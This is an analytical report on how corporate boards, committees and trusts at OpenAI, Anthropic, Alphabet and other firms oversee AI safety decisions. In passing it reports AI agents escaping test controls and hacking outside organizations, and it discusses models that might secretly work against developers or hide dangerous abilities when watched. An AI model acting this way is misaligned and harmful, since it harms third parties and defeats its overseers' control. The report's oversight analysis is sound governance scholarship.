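In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or work with outside experts.

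All three had worked on matters that the committee oversees. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni took part in the investigation of the July incident, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang co-led the program for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. In its November statement, OpenAI presents safety cases as one of its main improvements since July.

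The letter responds to several accusations that were circulating about them:

- They denied leaking information to The Information, a news site, for an article about model designs that are harder to monitor.
- Korbak and Balesni maintained that they had dealt with outside groups as part of their jobs, under policies that OpenAI was still developing. Balesni had kept his managers informed and had discussed his work with board members and senior executives.
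- Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident, through access to an executive's account that she had already asked the IT department to remove. She reported it within minutes.
- Nobody at OpenAI had asked them about an allegation concerning a shared board-level memo, so they had no chance to answer it.

This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for firing the three. A company can dismiss people for mishandling confidential material even if they work on safety and meant well. But the SSC still had reasons to find out what happened. OpenAI had told the public that the committee was overseeing the incident review, and had then fired the person who dealt with one of the outside investigators. The committee also depends on employees to tell it what managers leave out. If employees believe that candor could get them fired, the SSC will learn less, whatever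 its formal rights to information.

The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They also wanted OpenAI to circulate the letter among its staff. They did not ask the committee to reinstate them.

The SSC has more power over some of these requests than others. It can review safety practices, which should include the rules for working with outside experts. It could refuse a release because of a loss of monitorability. Management normally makes personnel decisions, so the committee probably could not have reversed the dismissals, although it could ask whether they had weakened the company's safety work. The memorandum does not require the committee to publish an answer to staff complaints, so its members could investigate them privately without leaving a public record.

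### The embedded assessors

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI offered them model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, according to its announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

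The assessors will gather evidence that the SSC's part-time directors can't collect themselves. They will concentrate on training and internal use, the stages where the SSC's authority is least certain. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

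The committee has no visible role in the arrangement. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, describes the limits on access and publication but does not mention the committee, nor do the passages ITPro quotes. OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

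Critics think the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

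The SSC could solve some of these problems if OpenAI gave it a role. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Someone has to decide whether a request protects confidential information or only hides an unfavorable finding. Managers whose work the finding criticizes are a poor choice. The committee's members could decide instead, since they could read the full text without making anything public.

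Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Reporting directly to the SSC would let the assessors tell the directors what they can't publish. Auditors of listed companies similarly report to the board's audit committee, because they are checking the managers' work.

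### Requests for the committee's records

At least one official, Blumenthal, has asked about the committee by name. In a September 9 letter, he asked OpenAI when the SSC had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also requested any committee recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out. He gave the company until September 24 to respond.

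These are good questions, but Blumenthal described the SSC as it was in May 2024, when its role was to make recommendations to the board. It has since gained the power to require safeguards and halt releases, so OpenAI could truthfully answer that nobody had rejected a recommendation without mentioning any occasion when the committee gave an order or decided not to.

Other inquiries could obtain the SSC's papers without naming the committee. Senator Josh Hawley, who leads a Senate subcommittee, called it "reckless" that OpenAI had kept testing after detecting problems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not list the documents he wanted, but he said developers are responsible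 for preventing cyberattacks during "model testing and development" as well as after release.

| Inquiry | What it sought | Connection to the SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Casar, August and September | Logs, and answers about earlier incidents and how OpenAI classified the models | The open questions he listed do not name it |
| Blumenthal, September 9 | When the SSC knew, what it did, and any rejected recommendations | Names it |
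| Hawley, September 9 | Answers to 16 questions, and records on policies and the handling of rogue AI activity | Could include its papers |
| Coalition of 15 states | Preservation of all potentially relevant documents and communications | Could include its minutes and briefings |
| California subpoena | Answers about cybersecurity incidents and risks | Unclear from the announcement |

OpenAI replied publicly to the senators in general terms. A spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. A letter from one senator can't force a company to hand over board papers, so Blumenthal had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation or on public pressure.

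California's lawsuit is a more promising way to get the records. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. What the company's directors knew is relevant to that claim. The OpenAI Foundation, to which the SSC belongs, is also a defendant. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, California could ask for the committee's minutes, its briefing papers and the written consent. OpenAI could withhold legal advice and ask the judge to keep other material confidential, so the public might see only the parts that lawyers quote in court.

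## Anthropic's safety and risk committee and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which the company described in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The committee appears weaker than OpenAI's. The chief executive and one other staff member normally decide whether to release a model, and the full board is the body best placed to overrule them. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board, and the company's seven founders control the election of the rest.

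### Before the committee

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, two years after its founding, to help keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic said the trust would hold a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust's power grew in stages. In late 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and a company spokesperson said that even at full strength it "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trust cannot do so directly, but it elects directors, and a majority of directors can fire a chief executive. Trust-elected directors became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, according to Anthropic's announcement.

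Trust-elected directors soon lost their majority. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted three of them: Narasimhan, Chris Liddell and Reed Hastings. The trust's fourth seat was empty. Stockholders had elected the other three directors: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break a three-to-three tie.

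Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, states that the trust's directors will make up "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. "Authorized" includes empty seats, so the trust can lose its majority among sitting directors if it is slow to fill a seat.

The board's safety work came mainly from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2025). The board approved changes to the policy and, like the trust, received the company's safety assessments. Neither the board nor the trust normally had to approve a release.

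*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that older versions of the policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not meet them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with published plans and risk assessments, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Who judges the risk now matters more, because a fixed rule no longer helps determine when to pause.

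### Who decides under the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, centers on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it.

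The board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism "promptly" after management decides, and can then object. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. The policy's governance section contains no commitment to give the board equivalent briefings, which is odd, because the board can give management orders and the trust can't. Directors can ask for a briefing.

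The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report in one case, when a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward". In such an analysis, Anthropic argues that a model adds little danger because rival models already pose similar risks.

Management can probably avoid the vote, though. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role, and the chief executive and the RSO approve the report containing it. An executive who wants to keep the decision away from the trustees has a reason to argue that the model is safe in its own right. That claim gets less scrutiny than an admission that the whole industry is taking risks, though it may deserve more.

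There is another gap because the approval clause mentions only Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't publish one with every release. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. The trustees could reasonably insist that the clause covers any decision that relies on marginal risk, but management could argue that the wording limits it to Risk Reports.

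The board can also remove the trust's approval right by amending the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi counted the veto points for the board and the trust among the commitments that seemed to matter most, but concluded that the policy depends on trusting Anthropic because the company can rewrite it at any time.

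The policy's scope is broader than the release power of OpenAI's committee. The chief executive and the RSO decide on development as well as deployment, and Risk Reports cover some models that only staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the company reviews models before internal deployment. But directors may hear about an internal deployment late, because Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

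The board might not learn of test failures through the policy. On July 30, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The policy entitles the board to quarterly updates on reports of staff violations, and to prompt notice of any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. But a model can attack an outside company without anyone at Anthropic having broken the policy.

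### Who can order outside review

The trust can order an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report and decide whether the review is public. Anthropic needs the trust's approval of the reviewers but only has to consult the board about them.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report when it covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a report "significantly redacted", so management can't avoid a review by denying that the omissions matter. Management has more control over the first condition, because the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

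That condition may soon matter. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its shares began trading. The summary also covers critics who accuse Anthropic of racing toward AI that can build itself, so the activated part may be the threshold for automated research, though this evidence is thin.

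A review doesn't by itself delay a model's release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. If the trustees ordered a review shortly before a release, they might not see the results until a month after customers got the model. The review could still be useful for later decisions, since reviewers can publish their disagreements and any concerns about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

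### What the committee can do

The October prospectus lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the committee's members, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust elected both, and neither is an executive, so the committee starts out more independent than OpenAI's did in May 2024, when Sam Altman was a member.

Members of the safety committee may not have to be independent. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as a "controlled company", a status that exempts Nasdaq-listed companies from some of the exchange's rules on independent directors. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq does not require a safety committee, so any bar on executives serving on one would have to come from Anthropic's own documents. Without such a bar, the board could add Dario Amodei to the safety committee by an ordinary vote.

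In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) gives the best public description of what the committee does: it "helps oversee model safety and security". This is Sharma's wording, and a committee charter could use stronger language. If the description is fair, the committee can review and advise, much like Boeing's, but can't stop a launch.

Other evidence also suggests that the committee cannot veto a launch. Sharma was looking for people at Anthropic who could say no to one and had every reason to mention a committee veto, but did not. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for release decisions to go to the board. If Anthropic doesn't expressly send releases to its full board, it is unlikely to have given two of its directors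 a veto over them.

The committee could have more power than this if the board has delegated some to it. For instance, Delaware law would let Anthropic's board delegate its vote on Risk Reports to the committee. Narasimhan and Liddell would then hold the right of approval in the marginal-risk cases, and under the default voting rules either of them could block approval. The July policy gives tasks to "the Board" and doesn't mention the committee.

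A charter would settle most questions about the safety and risk committee's scope and authority, but neither Sharma nor Stokel-Walker cites one. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits to the filing, including the proposed certificate of incorporation and the trust agreement. However, companies usually post committee charters on their websites instead of filing them with a prospectus.

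There is also no sign that the committee has gained powers since October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which covers the revised prospectus, describes the founders' and the trust's powers in the same terms as the first version and reports no change to the committee.

### The founders' 50.1% and the fourth seat

Before the share sale, Anthropic created a single Class F share for a holding company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder in the holding company has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, so Dario Amodei can't direct them alone. The arrangement ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

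The Class F share lets the founders control the election of three of the seven directors. The trust elects the other four, but one of those seats has extra approval requirements. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule the trust's choice for that seat. He thought the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is run.

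Fried may be right about normal times, but in a serious conflict the trust could be sure of filling only three seats, the same number as the founders. Whoever holds the seventh seat would have the deciding vote, and both sides have some influence over who that is.

The founders have a majority of the general stockholder vote, so they might also be able to abolish the safety committee by changing the bylaws, as *Hollinger* allows. This depends on what vote Anthropic's certificate of incorporation requires for such a change. If they did it to force through a launch, they would risk a lawsuit like the one Conrad Black lost.

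### A disputed release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies how the model could help a cyberattacker. Suppose the team reports, four days before a release, that the model can break into hospital networks and that the planned safeguards catch only some attempts. The chief executive wants to launch anyway, but the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) wants to wait.

The policy makes the chief executive and the RSO jointly responsible for the decision and lists approving deployments among the RSO's duties, so the release appears to need approval from both. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The RSO is a member of staff, so the chief executive could presumably appoint a replacement who was more likely to approve the release. Employees could report a breach of the policy, but the policy guarantees delivery to a director only for reports about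 the RSO's conduct, not for reports about the chief executive.

If the two committee members hear of the dispute, they can question management, put their objections in writing and ask for a board meeting. On the available evidence, they can't stop the launch themselves.

The full board can order the chief executive to delay the launch and can fire one who refuses. Either decision takes four votes if all seven directors attend, so Narasimhan and Liddell would need two more. Hastings and the director in the fourth trust seat could supply them. If that seat were empty, at least one of the three directors whom the founders' side elects, who include the chief executive, would have to vote against the launch.

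Anthropic's directors also have more room than OpenAI's to choose the launch. They must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose, while OpenAI's directors follow the mission-only rule on safety questions. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, from Boston 25 News, cites experts who say this leaves Anthropic wide leeway in judging whether it is benefiting society. A director could decide in good faith that the hospital risk is small and the lost revenue is large.

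The trust can block the release directly only if marginal risk is a major part of management's case. Otherwise the trustees can urge the directors to act, order an outside review, or replace trust-elected directors who won't listen. Replacing directors is a serious threat over several months, but the trustees could hardly find and appoint a new director by Friday. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, which overstates its power over an ordinary launch.

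| Who | Main powers over the release | Able to stop it by Friday? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides jointly with the RSO | Yes |
| RSO | Decides jointly with the chief executive | On paper, if the chief executive doesn't replace them |
| Safety and risk committee | Helps oversee model safety | Probably not |
| Full board | Can give orders to the chief executive or fire them | Yes, by majority vote |
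| LTBT | Approves some Risk Reports, orders reviews, elects and removes four directors | Only if the case rests heavily on marginal risk |
| Founders, as stockholders | Control the election of three directors | No |

If the board stopped the launch, the founders could not reverse the decision just by voting their Class F share. But all seven founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, could take the slower route of dissolving the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described nearly the same case to NPR, in which the founders and employees join forces after the trust's side delays a model by a few months for extra tests.

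Employees have a say because they hold their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on special matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The requirement that all seven founders agree is valuable protection because a single founder who sides with the trustees can keep the trust in place, but it offers no protection if the whole company wants to launch.

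Money could make the company more united. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a long delay might cost more than the lost sales. NPR puts the value of employees' combined shares at about $232 billion. Sharma suggests that boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. This would be a good first request for Anthropic's committee, which wouldn't need a veto to make it.

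The known example so far of Anthropic holding back came from its chief executive. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would start training its next major model in January instead of November. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and the article mentions no vote by the board or the committee. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety when its chief executive wants to, but it doesn't show outsiders what would happen if he didn't.

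### The unpublished trust agreement

For three years Anthropic described the trust publicly without publishing the agreement that governs it. Its 2023 account disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large that supermajority had to be. Critics on the forum LessWrong argued that the trust might therefore be powerless, because if the threshold was low enough, the investors it was supposed to restrain could get rid of it whenever it became inconvenient.

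Anthropic answered that the trust was an experiment and needed a way to correct mistakes, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Others defended the trust as a backstop that was never meant to manage the company day to day. These points were reasonable, but nobody outside the company could check how large the required supermajority was.

As loops found in October 2026, the public certificate of incorporation let stockholders convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent, so any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the agreement itself. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz still described the trust as opaque on October 22.

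Anthropic filed the agreement four days later, and it confirmed part of the criticism, that stockholders can dissolve the trust over the trustees' objections. But outside investors can't do so without the agreement of every founder. That requirement may not have existed in 2023. DT Next reports that Anthropic gave the founders new authority in the months before the offering, so the filed terms are poor evidence of how strong the trust was when the critics first asked.

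The agreement also limits who can sue to enforce it. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company can each do so. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Anthropic expects a market value above $1.4 trillion, so a stake of that size would cost at least tens of billions of dollars.

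Ordinary shareholders have a better chance of seeing the safety and risk committee's records than of enforcing the trust. Unlike OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's belongs to the company whose shares they own, so even a small shareholder can use section 220 to seek its minutes.

### Whether the overseers know enough about AI

Few members of the committee or the trust have worked on AI safety. Narasimhan is a physician who became chief executive of the drug company Novartis in 2018. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a deputy White House chief of staff, according to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment.

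Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, is a national security expert (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trust had more technical knowledge in 2023, when Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was a trustee.

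Technical experience matters because directors have to judge technical arguments. For example, a Risk Report may include an argument that a model is unlikely to be hiding dangerous abilities during tests. A director who has never designed such a test may not notice that the argument depends on the model behaving the same way when it detects that it is being watched. The committee can ask Anthropic's staff to explain, but their explanation would not be independent because they wrote the report.

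Anthropic's case for Narasimhan is that he has spent years "getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale". Drug companies have habits that AI companies lack: they decide before a trial what result would stop it, keep records that a regulator will read, and monitor for harm after a product goes on sale. A director with that background may be quicker than a machine-learning researcher to ask who has the authority to stop a test, or why nobody wrote down the reason for an exception. OpenAI's July incident called for questions like these.

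The comparison is limited because a drug company's chief executive has established trial methods and an outside regulator who can refuse approval. Anthropic's directors have neither, so they can't rely on procedure as much. Narasimhan's experience would be most useful alongside a member who could assess the technical evidence independently, and the committee has only two members. The trust could elect such a person to the board if its fourth seat is still empty, subject to whatever extra approval that seat requires. The board could then add them to the committee.

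## Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceX: AI risk under general board committees

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has no board committee devoted to AI safety. Its full board and three committees with broader jobs share oversight of AI risk, and no committee's published role includes approving or stopping the release of a model. Shareholders have asked Alphabet to be more specific, but its two founders have enough votes to defeat any such request. Microsoft and Meta each name AI in the charter of a general committee. The published safety policies of Amazon and of xAI, the Grok developer that SpaceX now owns, give no role to a board committee.

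### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

At Alphabet, AI safety most likely falls under the Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025. Its charter does not mention AI, but it gives the committee the job of helping the board oversee "many of the risks" facing the company, including "its principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks".

Alphabet set up the committee because of an antitrust dispute. Shareholders had sued the directors on the company's behalf for allowing anticompetitive conduct in search, advertising and the Google Play app store. To settle the case in 2025, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to reorganize how its board oversees compliance, according to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter to Alphabet's shareholders from a Canadian investor group. Under its charter, the committee reviews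 risks, monitors compliance programs and reports to the board. It can approve changes to the code of conduct and hire its own advisers, but it has no authority over products.

The committee's rights to information are much stronger. It can investigate any matter it thinks necessary, with "full access to all Alphabet books, records, facilities, and employees", and executives responsible for risk can contact it directly at any time. On paper, this goes further than the information rights in OpenAI's memorandum with California. But members have to know what to look for. Management reports to the committee "as necessary or appropriate", so a worrying test result at Google could go unreported to the committee without anyone breaking the charter. Boeing's safety committee, by contrast, must hear about significant safety events at every meeting.

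Another clause makes the committee's scope uncertain by excluding risks "for which other Board committees or the Board provide direct oversight". Alphabet told shareholders in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) that the full board has ultimate oversight of AI strategy and risk. Together, the two documents could be read as removing AI from the committee's job altogether. Alphabet doesn't seem to read them that way, because it also told shareholders that the committee oversees risks related to AI "as needed", though nobody outside the company knows who decides when that oversight is needed.

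Alphabet divides the remaining oversight by subject. The Audit Committee oversees financial risk and the reliability and capacity of the company's infrastructure, and the compensation committee oversees AI talent. The full board retains oversight of business strategy, product innovation and cybersecurity.

Alphabet has been more precise about who oversees an outage than about who oversees a dangerous model. If Gemini went offline for a day, the Audit Committee would clearly be responsible. Responsibility would be less clear if staff at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, discovered that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. The danger is arguably an operational and reputational risk, which would put it before the Risk and Compliance Committee, but it also concerns product innovation, which the full board oversees.

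The two risk committees also have the same three members, so they are less separate than they seem. Roger Ferguson chairs both, and Marty Chávez and Robin Washington are the other members, according to Alphabet's *Audit Committee*. This makes it less likely that a problem will be missed because each committee leaves it to the other. It also means that three part-time directors oversee the accounts of one of the world's largest companies as well as most of its legal and operational risks. All three must be independent, and the Risk and Compliance Committee must meet at least four times a year. The board can replace that committee's members at any time and decides on changes to its charter.

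### What twelve safety frameworks say about boards

Microsoft and Meta have been more explicit. According to SHARE, the charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee covers responsible AI, and a May 2024 charter gives Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversight of generative AI. Naming AI in a charter at least establishes which directors should ask about it, but it doesn't let them stop a release, and SHARE cites both charters as examples of oversight, not of approval rights. The committees' names also suggest that the two companies treat AI mainly as a matter of public policy, privacy and compliance, which is different from asking whether a model is too dangerous to release.

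These charters are separate from a company's frontier safety framework, its published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the board has a committee that oversees "all decisions involving risk". A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% that it barely mentions it, and 90% that it covers it in comprehensive detail.

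OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this criterion, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine companies scored 10% or below, and seven of them, including Google DeepMind, scored zero.

| Company | Where its documents place AI risk | Score for a board risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The full board and three general committees | 0% (Google DeepMind's framework) |
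| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, for responsible AI | 10% |
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, for generative AI | 0% |
| Amazon | Senior managers and legal counsel, who receive the most serious test results | 0% |
| SpaceX | No board committee in xAI's framework | 0% (xAI's framework) |

A committee can score highly without having the power to stop a launch. OpenAI scored 90% for a passage that lets its Safety and Security Committee review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision belongs to the board. Naver received the same score, although its framework goes further and has the board or its risk management committee make the final decision.

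Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down because its framework gave tasks to the whole board and named no committee. They graded the May 2025 version, before Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee in October 2026. The disclosure might not raise the score much, since Anthropic's July 2026 policy still doesn't mention the committee. Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight bodies outside the board because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. On the two criteria combined, Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 45%.

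The study's main limitation is that the researchers graded only what companies put in their frameworks. Meta scored zero even though it had a committee charter covering generative AI. The scores therefore don't measure how much a board actually discusses AI safety. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes, or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and risks), although its framework committed it to sharing such results.

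The scores are still useful because employees are supposed to follow their company's framework when a test goes badly. At Amazon, the testing team must report a result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Of the three, the senior vice president has the most to lose from a delay. Amazon's directors may well hear about the result too, but the framework doesn't require anyone to tell them.

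A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. xAI then released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final version of the framework, from August 2025, left them out. There may be an innocent explanation, such as badly chosen thresholds, but directors would have had good reason to ask, and a safety committee's job is to find out. The framework predates SpaceX's purchase of xAI, so its scores are not evidence of what SpaceX's own directors do.

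### A request to put AI in the charter

At Alphabet's June 2026 annual meeting, SHARE, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada along with other investors, proposed that the board update the Audit Committee's charter to provide "formal oversight on the responsible development and deployment" of AI. This oversight would also cover AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would review important matters, including AI strategy, regulation and how the company carried out its own AI policies, and discuss them with the full board.

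The investors were partly reacting to Alphabet's rewrite of its charters in October 2025, which removed civil and human rights from the Audit Committee's charter. The charter had covered them since 2020. Earlier in 2025, Google had dropped a commitment in its AI Principles not to pursue certain harmful uses, including some weapons and surveillance. SHARE wrote that shareholders were left wondering whether the board had known about the change to the AI Principles. The proposed wording would have made the committee responsible for reviewing such decisions.

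Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. It argued that the full board was already responsible for AI risk and regularly discussed AI strategy, and that the committees' broad charters let them stay "nimble and flexible" as new risks appeared. It also argued that the directors had enough expertise not to need a "prescriptive" charter, and that the company already published model cards and a yearly report on responsible AI.

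SHARE replied convincingly to the last point that model cards inform shareholders about models, not about what directors do. It also noted that Alphabet first explained how it divides AI oversight only because it had to respond to the proposal. The proposal therefore had some effect before the vote. But an explanation in a proxy statement does not create a duty, and Alphabet could describe the arrangement differently next year without changing any charter.

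Alphabet's regular board discussions of AI strategy are also limited evidence that the board oversees AI safety. A board can spend hours on chips, data centers and competitors without asking about a failed safety test. Boeing's directors discussed airplanes, but that did not ensure they oversaw airplane safety.

The proposal was modest, asking the Audit Committee only to review and discuss, not to approve releases. Its focus on human rights would suit a biased or intrusive product better than a model that attacks computer networks, although a severe attack would presumably affect human rights too. Choosing the Audit Committee was slightly odd, since Alphabet had just moved oversight of most legal and operational risk to the new committee. This might have made little practical difference, because the same three directors sat on both.

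SHARE argued that written assignments were becoming normal. It cited research by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, which found that 63% of the S&P 100 (a group of the largest US companies) had given AI oversight to a specific committee, most often an audit or technology committee. Slightly less than half of the US investors surveyed thought such oversight should be written into a committee charter or another governing document.

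Alphabet's shareholders rejected the proposal and the nine other investor proposals on the ballot, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board* reports that a year earlier they rejected all 13 proposals, some of which also concerned AI. Meta's shareholders voted down ten proposals in 2026. One, which asked for a report on the oversight of AI data use, got about 10% of the vote, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026).

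### How founders' votes affect the totals

These defeats don't show how outside investors feel, because some shares carry many more votes than others. Alphabet's Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own almost 90% of the Class B shares. That gives Page 27.4% of all votes and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% together.

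Page and Brin's share of the votes actually cast is higher than their share of all possible votes, because some other shareholders don't take part. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders were present or represented for 12.95 billion of the 14.18 billion possible votes. The two founders' shares carry about 7.48 billion votes, or 58% of that turnout. A proposal they both voted against would fail even if every other participating shareholder voted for it, because it would get at most 42% of the votes.

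A 2025 human rights proposal at Alphabet got 4.5% of the total vote but an estimated 11.9% of the independent vote, according to CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech*. At the same ratio, a proposal with half of the independent vote would get about 19% overall. In 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received 31%, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it would have received 96% without the Class B shares.

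But founder control does not explain every defeat. A proposal with 11.9% of the independent vote would have lost badly even if Page and Brin had not voted. Many large investors agree with boards on such questions, or at least don't want to use shareholder votes to manage the details of a committee's work.

Meta's results are harder to interpret because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the company's votes. The 10% for the AI data proposal probably understates its support among other shareholders. Another proposal, which got about 20%, would have made Meta publish voting results by share class, showing the size of any gap.

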